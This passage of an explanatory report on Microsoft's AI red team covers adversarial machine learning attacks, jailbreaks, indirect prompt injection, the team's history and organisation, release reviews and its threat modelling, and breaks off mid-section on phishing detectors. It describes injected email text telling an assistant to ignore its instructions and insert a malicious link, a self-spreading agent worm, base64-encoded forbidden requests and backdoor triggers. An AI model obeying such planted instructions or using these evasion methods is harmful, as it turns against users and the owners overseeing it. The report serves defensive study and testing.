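# AI red teaming at Microsoft: predicting how adversaries would attack or misuse deployed machine learning systems

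## What adversarial machine learning and AI red teaming are

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. These systems learn their behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by programmers, and the attacks exploit that difference. An AI red team attacks AI systems with their owners' permission to find failures before others do. Microsoft dates the founding of its own team to 2018. The red team has to work out which of the attacks known from research someone would actually use against a given product, and whether there is an easier way in that researchers have never studied.

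*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, what the attacker can access (such as the training data or only the inputs), and how much the attacker knows. For systems that classify or predict, it lists three aims: making the system unusable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting confidential information. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, while in a black-box attack, the attacker may only be able to send it inputs and see the outputs.

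### Five attacks on a spam filter

Suppose a simple spam filter learns a weight for every word from mail that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. "Prize" counts heavily towards spam, and "agenda" a little against it. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and sends the message to the junk folder if the total passes a threshold.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Here the sender removes "prize" and adds words typical of office meetings until the message's total score falls below the threshold. The filter itself stays the same. Vassilev and colleagues trace demonstrations against spam filters that add up word scores in this way to 2004. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

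Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. In the crudest version, label flipping, the attacker gets spam labeled "legitimate" into the training mail, for instance by pressing "not spam" from many accounts. In a cleverer version from 2008, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter that trains on such messages as spam comes to treat the ordinary words as suspicious and starts to junk legitimate mail, such as invoices, which leads people to switch it off. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails in several attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through.

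A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one in a spam filter, an attacker adds a phrase that nobody else uses to training messages labelled "legitimate". The trained filter then lets any message with that phrase into the inbox. It handles all other mail as before, so a test on ordinary mail shows nothing wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. Spammers already control the later inputs because they write their own messages.

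In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by querying it. The sender mails thousands of test messages to their own account, notes which ones go to the junk folder, and trains a second filter on those results. The copy only has to behave similarly to the original for the sender to practise evasion on it in private. Because the sender can see all of the copy's weights, this turns a black-box problem into something close to a white-box one. Researchers did this to the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint, training a substitute model and using what they learned from it to get past the real one. The case is listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI systems, as a demonstration that led to no criminal use.

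Membership inference, the last of the five, reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than new ones, so one common test labels a record a "member" if the model's error on it is below the average for training examples. Against the filter, this would show whose mail the company had collected. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

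### When a model reads data as instruction

A large language model generates text by continuing the text it is given, and its developers usually train it to refuse certain requests. These refusals give attackers a new target. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. To cover such attacks, the NIST taxonomy adds a fourth attacker aim, "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use.

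The other new class, prompt injection, is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the product fetches all reach the model as one stream of text, with no separate channel for instructions. Vassilev and colleagues liken this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command.

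If the spam filter is replaced with an assistant built on a language model, which reads the inbox, sorts it and drafts replies, the spammer no longer has to guess the weights of words. The spammer can write an instruction to the assistant in the message, and the assistant may carry it out. Hiding instructions in outside content that a model reads and obeys is called indirect prompt injection, or XPIA at Microsoft. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the person typing is the attacker, the person typing is often the victim, and the attacker controls only something that the product will later read.

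Attacks can do more harm when they target agents, AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by using tools and taking actions. A filter that misjudges a message makes a single mistake, but an email agent that obeys a malicious message can do whatever its permissions allow. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a malicious email could instruct the agent to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, which would make the injection a worm.

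### Undermining a system and repurposing it

The attacks on the filter all undermine it. Undermining a system means making it fail, leak information or act against its owner or users. An adversary can also repurpose a system, which means using its ordinary abilities for a harmful end that its makers did not intend. For example, a spammer can use a text generator to write spam in any language and in as many versions as they want, and every version may be fluent and free of errors. Repurposing is a different kind of threat because there may be no malfunction to find.

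A jailbreak combines the two threats. If the generator refuses to write a fraudulent message, the sender has to get around the refusal before using the model for fraud. Often, though, no jailbreak is necessary. Someone who asks for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice will get one, and nothing in the request shows that the invoice is fictitious. The NIST taxonomy covers only the circumvention of restrictions and deliberately leaves aside which misuses the restrictions are there to prevent, so a red team that tested only what the taxonomy covers would miss the fake invoice reminder.

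In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) count the misuse of AI against other people's systems, for example through automated cyberattacks, among the risks outside the usual scope of cybersecurity. They regard open-weight models as a complication because anyone can download, run and alter the parameters (the numbers set during training). Attackers therefore have full access from the start, and the developer cannot fix copies already released.

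### From war games to AI

Red teaming, the practice of playing one's own enemy, is much older than the computer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins with *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) attributes the colour only to its association with the Soviets. If the Prussian game already used red for the enemy, the Soviet association can explain only why the colour stuck.

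The idea entered computer security in the 1960s, when time-sharing put several users' programs into one machine's memory at once. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, quote Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency, who told a conference in 1967 that programs "must be considered to be hostile". By then, RAND staff were breaking into early time-sharing systems for the government. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force reported that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to get round the security controls of existing systems.

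The best-documented early case is the Air Force's attack on Multics, then the most secure commercial operating system. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), written by two of the people involved, explains that the Air Force had proposed a project to improve the system's security, but the manufacturer, Honeywell, declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. The Air Force then attacked the system to produce evidence. The team planted a trap door that opened only with a key, so that neither accident nor quality testing would set it off. The trigger phrase in the poisoned spam filter works the same way. They planted another trap door, harmless as it stood, in the development system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Honeywell unwittingly shipped it to a computer in the Pentagon. Although the published report of 1974 hinted at its existence, nobody found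 it for about a year. The exercise convinced Honeywell that Multics was not secure enough, and the security improvements went ahead.

The term "red teaming" caught on late in AI. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in the field without a military or security background had heard of it. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

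### Penetration tests, benchmarks and blue teams

People use "red teaming" loosely, and three neighbouring activities are easy to confuse with it.

A penetration test looks for technical ways into a system within an agreed scope. For the email assistant, testers might try to break into the server that runs it and then report the vulnerabilities they find. A red team starts from what an adversary wants, such as the finance director's correspondence, and uses any route that gets it, whether through the server, a planted message, or a phone call to the help desk. Majumdar and colleagues think a red team should also question a project's assumptions before anyone builds anything, including whether the problem needs AI at all. They criticize AI red teaming for having narrowed to finding flaws in finished models.

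A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method. It typically yields an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal, and is good for comparing models or versions. It cannot reveal kinds of failure that its designers did not think of, and finding those is the main reason to have a red team. In practice, benchmarks and red teaming overlap. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate red teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts written to provoke failures that other people then reuse as tests. Whoever writes the prompts decides what counts as harm for everyone who reuses them. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that a success rate from one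 session may not recur in the next, and that a rate for a banking chatbot can mislead if the test prompts have nothing to do with banking.

*Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) describes cybersecurity exercises in which a red team carries out attacks while a blue team protects its assets. For the email assistant, the blue team would be the people who watch the logs, restrict what the assistant may do and respond when an injection gets through. Majumdar and colleagues want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team for as long as the system exists, because they say red teaming is a performance if nobody acts on the findings.

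### What changes when the target is a trained model

When a tester finds a hole in ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. The spam filter favors messages about agendas because of a weight learned from the training mail, not a line of code. In a large neural network, the equivalent of that weight may be spread over so many parameters that nobody can find it by inspecting them. Sinha and colleagues note that such models regularly fail in ways people did not predict, that it is often hard to tell afterwards why they failed, and that many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. By 2025, researchers had studied altered images that fool classifiers for more than a decade, but had made little progress on making the classifiers robust. Some flaws outside AI also lack a general fix. For Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, the industry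 blocks the specific attacks it knows about and makes the rest harder to carry out.

Generative models also vary from one run to the next. The same prompt can produce a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that the attack won't work later. In 2023, Microsoft gave this as a reason for running several rounds of attacks within one operation. It said the work also needs repeating because developers keep changing a product's underlying instructions and, in its experience, AI systems change faster than traditional software.

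AI systems can also cause harm without an attacker. The email assistant might invent a meeting or draft an insulting reply when the user asked for neither. Security practitioners use the term "failure modes" for the distinct ways a system can go wrong, with or without an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws such as plain inaccuracy because they fall outside adversarial machine learning, whereas Microsoft's red team probes for failures that ordinary users would meet. The wider scope seems right, but old habits make it harder to adopt. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that AI red teaming's focus on malicious outsiders, inherited from the military and cybersecurity, sidelines harms that involve no attacker, such as a model reinforcing racial stereotypes or serving speakers of some dialects badly.

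Because of differences like these, some people think AI red teaming should be a separate discipline, with its own centres for reporting vulnerabilities and its own rules for those who look for them. They fear that the routines of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues disagree, arguing that attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it is in the model or the software around it. Their argument is strong for deliberate attacks but weaker for failures that involve no attack, such as the invented meeting and the insulting reply. The two communities have worked separately. None of the 69 papers on cyber red teams that Sinha and colleagues reviewed mentions an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams do, but none of them reports the scanning and vulnerability analysis that a conventional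 red team would do first.

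## How Microsoft organises its AI red team

Microsoft's AI Red Team started in cybersecurity and later took in people who study other kinds of harm. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads it, wrote in a column for SC Media that he founded the team in 2018, and Microsoft gives the same year. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with him, gives 2019. The discrepancy probably matters little, since, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team grew out of red teaming that people at the company were already doing.

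Siva Kumar told CSO Online of a running joke that everyone in the field would fit into a 14-foot catamaran. He recruited cybersecurity experts, who attacked machine learning systems much as their colleagues attacked other software. They looked for ordinary vulnerabilities and for altered inputs that would fool a classifier. He said that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other persistent attackers.

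### Security testers join researchers of societal harm

Forough Poursabzi, meanwhile, was leading researchers from around the company who were studying whether generative AI could cause harm, either because somebody intended it or because of flaws that nobody had noticed in training and evaluation. She worked for Aether (AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), a Microsoft team that studies emerging risks and longer-term questions about the technology. Ray says in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a feature Microsoft published in July 2024, that the two groups decided they would be stronger together. They formed a broader red team that assesses security and societal harm side by side.

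The email assistant shows why that makes sense. A security tester wants to know whether a planted message can make the assistant forward the inbox to a stranger. A researcher of societal harm might ask whether it drafts colder replies to people with foreign names. Both have to learn how the product works and which model it runs on, and both test it by writing inputs and checking the outputs.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, forced the team to change again, because the attacks it had developed against earlier machine learning systems no longer worked against large language models. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the team had to "retool completely". The number of products to test was also growing too fast for the team to do all the testing by hand, so it built PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for automating attacks.

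As its work changed, the team added new kinds of staff. By 2024 these included a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and the team's members spoke 17 languages, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu. In 2026 Siva Kumar mentioned a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. These specialists judge models' answers as well as provoke them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can reliably recognise simple things such as hate speech in another model's output, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where only an expert can tell whether an answer would help someone do harm. For chatbots that talk to people in distress, the team has been writing guidelines with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, because it is often unclear what a good reply to a grieving user would be.

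Language skills matter for a similar reason. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the models' refusals held up surprisingly well outside English, even though the last stage of their training used only English. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume the same for languages with much less training text. They also point out that what counts as harmful differs between political and cultural settings, so translating an English list of test prompts would not be enough.

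Red teaming is hard on the people who do it because they read and view a disproportionate amount of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues think any AI red team needs a way for its members to step back from an operation, as well as mental health support.

### Who finds, who fixes and who measures

The red team identifies risks but does not fix them. Microsoft gives product teams the resources to develop mitigations, which are changes that make an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. Ray says the red team is separate from the people who build the technology.

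This arrangement spares the testers from judging their own repairs, and a delayed launch does not count as their failure. But a finding is useful only to the extent that the product team is willing to act on it, so Majumdar and colleagues' warning that red teaming can become mere performance is especially relevant here.

Several other groups handle the work between a red team finding and its fix. The Office of Responsible AI, which oversees Microsoft's internal rules for AI, works with the red team to define what content counts as harmful. Whether a joke in a generated email amounts to harassment, for example, depends on a written policy. Security testers rarely need such help because they can usually reproduce a vulnerability and agree on its severity. The red team contributes to the definitions particularly when a new model can do something that earlier ones could not. For example, it has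 looked into how criminals might use a more persuasive model for scams.

The red team passes the problems it finds to the Responsible AI Measurement Team, which works out how serious they are. If a tester gets the email assistant to write an insulting reply, for example, someone still has to measure whether this happens once in ten attempts or once in a million, which is different work from finding the first case. Partner teams also run standard safety benchmarks, such as DecodingTrust and ToxiGen.

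Product teams also do some red teaming themselves. The group behind Copilot Health, a service that answers questions using people's medical records and data from wearable devices, ran its own exercises before release, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). After launching its first image generator in 2025, the Microsoft AI division built a safety-testing platform for its own products and used it to test its second image generator.

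A separate red team attacks Microsoft's conventional software. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that the two teams work increasingly closely because agents combine the risks of ordinary software with those of AI. Sinha and colleagues would presumably like them to work more closely still. The teams' work already overlaps, since the AI team also looks for conventional software flaws. In one operation, it found a flaw that a team testing only models would have missed. A video-processing product relied on an outdated component, and an attacker could have used a specially made video file to reach internal systems through it.

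### How much the team tests

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the products into models, which usually run in the cloud for other software to call on, and systems, which build models into copilots, plugins and other applications and features. Siva Kumar wrote in his SC Media column that the products included every flagship model on Azure OpenAI (Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models), every flagship Copilot and every release of Microsoft's own Phi models. In 2021 the team concentrated on application security, but a growing part of its work since then has dealt with harmful content.

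In 2025 the team carried out more than 100 operations, which Microsoft describes as an increase of 1.5 times over the year before. If that means one and a half times as many, the team ran about 67 in 2024, and most of the operations counted since 2021 took place that year, unless the two publications count operations differently. These counts measure effort and do not show how many serious flaws the team found or how many of those the product teams fixed.

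### Where the team fits into a release

Every AI product at Microsoft has to meet the company's Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019, revised it in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and rebuilt the whole document over the year to mid-2026. The new version has core requirements for all models, platforms and applications, and extra ones for cases such as agents or the most capable models. Unlike earlier versions, it also covers AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other companies and deploys.

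A team that wants to release a product or feature that uses generative AI first answers a short set of factual questions about it. An automated system uses the answers to assign requirements suited to the release's risk. Experts then advise the team and check its work. Nearly 2,500 products and features went through this review between July 2025 and June 2026, and about 30% of them involved agents.

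Some cases get a closer look, called a Sensitive Use review. The possible triggers are a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. Microsoft has handled over 1,900 such cases since 2019, more than 450 of them in the year to June 2026.

Microsoft reserves the AI Red Team for "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios". The team runs a little over 100 operations a year, or about one for every 25 of the nearly 2,500 reviews. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different twelve-month periods and one operation can include several products. Still, it suggests that most releases reach customers without a red team operation of their own.

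That may be reasonable, since a new button in a product that the team attacked last month hardly needs another operation. But much then depends on the sorting, which begins with answers from the people who want to release the product. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to this step. Sorting is difficult when a product looks harmless on the questionnaire but has a weakness that nobody thought to ask about, which is the kind a red team is supposed to find.

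The development of Copilot Cowork shows how Microsoft's reviewers, AI Red Team and product teams work together. Cowork is an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and carries out other tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account. It is similar to the email assistant in the earlier examples. Because it can act by itself, it qualified for a Sensitive Use review. The reviewers and the AI Red Team together identified the main risks, including jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy. The team developing Cowork then tested for these risks and added safeguards. For example, Cowork must ask the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft released the agent to a limited group of customers in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June.

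In Microsoft's account of this case, the red team helped to predict the attacks and the developers ran the tests. Microsoft reports that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance", but gives no figures and no baseline for comparison.

### Who can hold back a release

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers the company's most capable models. It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. The first version appeared in February 2025 and the current one a year later. The framework deals with five abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The first version covered carrying out cyberattacks, doing expert-level work autonomously, and helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2026 version added harmful manipulation of people at scale and loss of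 control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

Microsoft first screens a model with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, on the theory that dangerous abilities will not appear without them. It does this several times during development and at least every six months afterwards. If the model performs at the frontier, testers assess it more deeply and try to bring out its full abilities, for instance by training it further on the task or connecting it to useful tools. They then rate each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. If a rating is high or critical, the model needs safeguards and another assessment, and the rating must fall to medium or low before release.

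The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which has to make the case that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards will allow a secure release. Microsoft commits to pausing both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The framework does not give the AI Red Team a veto. Internal auditors and the board of directors oversee the process, and a council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets every quarter to oversee responsible AI across the company.

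Microsoft is less specific about ordinary products. It says that assessment teams review the test results and safeguards at each release checkpoint, but it does not say who can refuse a release.

OpenAI once had a formal part in these decisions. In October 2023, ahead of an AI safety summit in Britain, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that the two companies ran jointly to review frontier models before release, as AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) records. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model inside the finished product, according to a passage quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*. This second review made sense because a product can add safeguards that the bare model lacks. It can also add weaknesses, for example by giving a model that could only answer questions the ability to forward email.

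Some of the 2026 framework's wording is open to interpretation. For example, a model counts as a high biological risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a moderately skilled person trying to make a known weapon, and people can reasonably disagree about what is meaningful. Microsoft has not yet set any levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, and says it is still researching how to test for them. These problems are common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades such documents from a number of developers and gives every one less than 25% for defining how much risk is tolerable, largely because their thresholds rely on words like "severe" that nobody can measure.

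Most developers score close to zero in the same study for commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Microsoft's 2026 text includes such a commitment and lists open-ended red teaming as one of the methods. The study also criticises frameworks that lack a record of changes, because outsiders cannot tell a sensible update from an unannounced weakening of commitments. Microsoft now includes a change log, but its last entry, "Other edits and additions for clarity and transparency", does not specify what changed.

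### Help from outside

In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft worked with ten firms that have general experience in AI risk and red teaming. It also worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For frontier models, Microsoft employees who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outsiders. Some outsiders test the model directly, while others only review tests that Microsoft has already run.

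On 5 May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and with the UK's AI Security Institute. Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for threats to national security has to involve governments because they and their agencies have expertise that nobody else has. For example, knowing which steps have defeated real weapons programmes helps in judging whether a model's advice on a weapon is dangerous, and governments do not publish that information.

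Under the American agreement, officials can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, the tester learns that the refusal worked that time, but not what information the model could provide. Testing without refusals shows what an attacker would gain from a successful jailbreak. The British agreement covers research on dangerous abilities, how well safeguards work, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations.

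The AI Red Team's newest arrangement is the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), launched on 27 July 2026. EXTRA supports research on AI safety and security through gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. It also includes a network of specialists in particular attacks, languages, regions or technical subjects who can join red team operations directly. Microsoft says in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no internal team can fully replicate the expertise and regional understanding needed to find many of the most dangerous failures.

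The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft cannot demand particular results or require the labs to test its products. They also seem to be small. NYU (2026) reported that its Alignment Research Group had received $25,000. If that was typical, all 18 gifts came to $450,000. A gift of $25,000 can support research that a lab is already doing, but it will not pay for a new team of full-time researchers. The network of specialists looks like a more promising way to examine Microsoft's own products, but the company was still building it in July.

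### A company testing itself

An old objection remains. Microsoft profits from releasing products, so it has reasons not to look too hard for problems, to rate the ones it finds as minor, and to keep quiet about them. Separating the red team from the developers helps with the first of these, but the testers, the developers and the executives who make the decisions all still work for the same company.

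Microsoft's main reason for seeking outside help is that its own staff cannot speak every language or understand every weapon. Hiring a chemical weapons specialist, however, does little to answer the objection about incentives if Microsoft chooses and pays the specialist and decides what to publish.

The government institutes come closest to an answer. Microsoft does not employ their evaluators, who may see a model without its safeguards. However, CAISI's evaluations concentrate on national security, so they are unlikely to cover harms such as an assistant serving speakers of some dialects badly. Even for the most dangerous abilities, Microsoft's framework leaves the decision about release to its own executives. University labs can study whatever they like, including dialects, but may have no access to a product until it is on sale.

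Internal red teaming is still useful, because outsiders usually cannot attack a product before its release and rarely see its code or logs. Microsoft's researchers have also been candid about their methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and others at the company have found serious problems with the success rates that red teams report. A company also has a selfish reason to look for flaws, because its customers will blame it if criminals find them first.

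Insiders still miss flaws that outsiders find. Outside researchers discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that Microsoft's customers rely on. Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The episode is a good argument for letting many unconnected people look for flaws, though it does not prove that the red team was careless, since no team finds everything.

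The most serious gap seems to be in what Microsoft publishes. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five operations in useful detail, but identify the targets only in general terms, such as "State-of-the-art LLM", so readers cannot check whether a given product still has the weakness. Microsoft has good reasons to withhold some details, since publishing an attack shows others how to carry it out. Those reasons do not apply to figures for how often attacks on Cowork succeeded before and after the fixes. Publishing such figures would do more to answer the objection than another reorganisation.

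Microsoft's competitors face the same objection. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all have dedicated AI red teams, according to CSO Online. When Google introduced its team, SecurityWeek described its task as carrying out complex technical attacks on AI systems. That sounds more like the group Siva Kumar first assembled than the one he leads now, which includes a psychologist and a linguist. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI as well as Microsoft. The American evaluators can therefore compare unreleased models from three rival companies, which the companies' own red teams cannot do.

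## How a red team predicts what adversaries will try

No red team has time to try every known attack on every product. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, a talk he gave while working at Microsoft, Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years. For Microsoft's AI Red Team, prediction mostly means deciding which attacks to try first. The team does not publish dates or probabilities for the attacks it expects.

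### The five parts of a threat model

The team describes each attack with a threat model. The version that Bullwinkel and colleagues set out identifies the system, the actor who might attack it, the tactics and techniques they would use, the weakness they would exploit and the impact. One of their examples is an assistant that summarises a user's email.

The system is the whole product, which here includes the language model, the mailbox it reads and the window where the summary appears. The actor is whoever the team imitates, here a scammer who cannot log in to the assistant and can only email the user.

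Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and techniques are the methods an attacker uses to complete them, such as a jailbreak. The red team also records the procedure, which is the exact steps needed to repeat the attack. For example, a scammer might use a technique called indirect prompt injection, sending an email with hidden text that tells an AI assistant to ignore its previous instructions and put a malicious link in its summary of the email.

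The weakness is whatever makes the attack possible, which here is that language models often fail to distinguish the developer's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or send private data to the scammer if the user clicks on it.

Once the team has written an attack down like this, it can find related ones by changing one part at a time. If the assistant can also forward email, the scammer no longer needs the user to click on anything. If the actor is instead a well-meaning colleague who writes "ignore my last message and use the new figures", the same weakness might lead the assistant to mistake the sentence for a command and leave the earlier message out of the summary.

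An attack can also depend on more than one weakness. If the product displays working links from strangers, the scammer relies on that weakness too, and the product team has another place to stop the attack.

### Working backwards from harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, even though it comes last in the threat model, because they think this makes operations more likely to find problems that matter in the real world. The red team first considers what harm the product could do and then works out how an adversary might cause it.

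If the team started from a technique instead, testers who know a lot about altered images might spend a week showing that a doctored logo leads the email assistant to name the wrong company in a summary. That would be a real error, but it might not harm anyone. If the testers start from a harm, such as a stranger reading the finance director's correspondence, they will think of quite different attacks. The stranger could plant an instruction in an email for the language model to follow, or could bypass the model by guessing a weak password or exploiting an outdated program that opens attachments.

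Adversaries may have many ways to cause a single harm, so the team narrows the list by considering what the model can do and where people will use it.

Some attacks disguise a forbidden request in an encoding such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may be able to decode the request and comply, but a smaller model may be unable to decode it, so testing the smaller model with encoded requests would probably waste the team's time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained". Similarly, a model that knows only rudimentary chemistry may not need testing by an expert on chemical weapons.

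An ability that makes a model more useful can also make it easier to attack. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions. Customers want this ability, but it may also make a model more susceptible to jailbreaks, which are themselves instructions. An attack that the team rules out because one version of a model lacks the necessary ability may work on the next version, so the team has to reconsider such attacks whenever the model changes.

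Where a model is used matters because the same model might help one customer write short stories and another summarise patients' records. An invented detail does no harm in a story, but in a medical summary it could lead to the wrong treatment. A model used in a hospital may therefore deserve more of the team's time than a much more capable one used in a writing tool.

The main drawback of starting from harm is that someone has to think of the harm first, which Bullwinkel and colleagues concede is often difficult. It is presumably hardest when a model can do something no earlier model could, because there are no past incidents to learn from. Testers who explore a product without a plan can find harms nobody had listed, and the team can then work backwards from those.

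### Whom the team imitates

Which attacks are worth trying also depends on the actor the red team is imitating. A state's hackers may want to stay in a network unnoticed for months, while an amateur may only want a screenshot of a chatbot swearing.

The team began by imitating hostile states. It still does, but it now also imitates what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", Siva Kumar told CSO Online. The teenager has no particular expertise, but has plenty of time and wants to see what they can get the chatbot to say. Curious users like this found many of the most significant jailbreaks and prompt injections.

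An attacker can also be good at hacking and know nothing about AI. In an exercise Microsoft described in 2023, the red team played such an adversary and used only traditional tools and methods. It found poor encryption, badly configured workspaces, and storage accounts that gave overly broad access to models and training data. It also showed that a model file can carry malware, which an engineer who downloads the model may unknowingly run. Microsoft presented the exercise as a correction to security professionals who believed attacking AI takes exotic algorithms.

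Some of the people the team imitates mean no harm. In one operation, the team acted as an average user of an image generator. It asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the results by hand to see whether the model reproduced stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately bypasses the safeguards to get it.

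Ordinary users can also cause trouble for the company that runs the system. CSO Online recounts how Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which nobody had hacked, invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on the policy, and a court held the airline responsible.

AI has made it less safe for red teams to assume, as they have tended to, that unskilled attackers will use few techniques. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, as reported in IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The stage of an attack where people used AI was often a better guide to how dangerous they were than the number of techniques, because the more dangerous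 attackers concentrated on the operationally demanding stages.

### How criminals got past a phishing detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence on what real attackers do. The title refers to a type of attack that researchers have studied intensively. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each part of an input, showing how much the model's score would change if that part changed slightly. The spam filter described earlier computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where xᵢ is the number of times word i appears and wᵢ is its weight. Its gradient is the list of weights (w₁, w₂, …), so anyone who has the gradient knows which words to remove.

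In a deep neural network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so an attacker who wants to disguise an image has to compute the gradient for that image. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process until the model misclassifies the image. Computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters, which the owners of most commercial systems keep private.

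To find out whether criminals actually do this, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from inputs of this kind. They then asked a well-known cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages scored too close to the detector's threshold to be classified automatically, so human experts had to decide.

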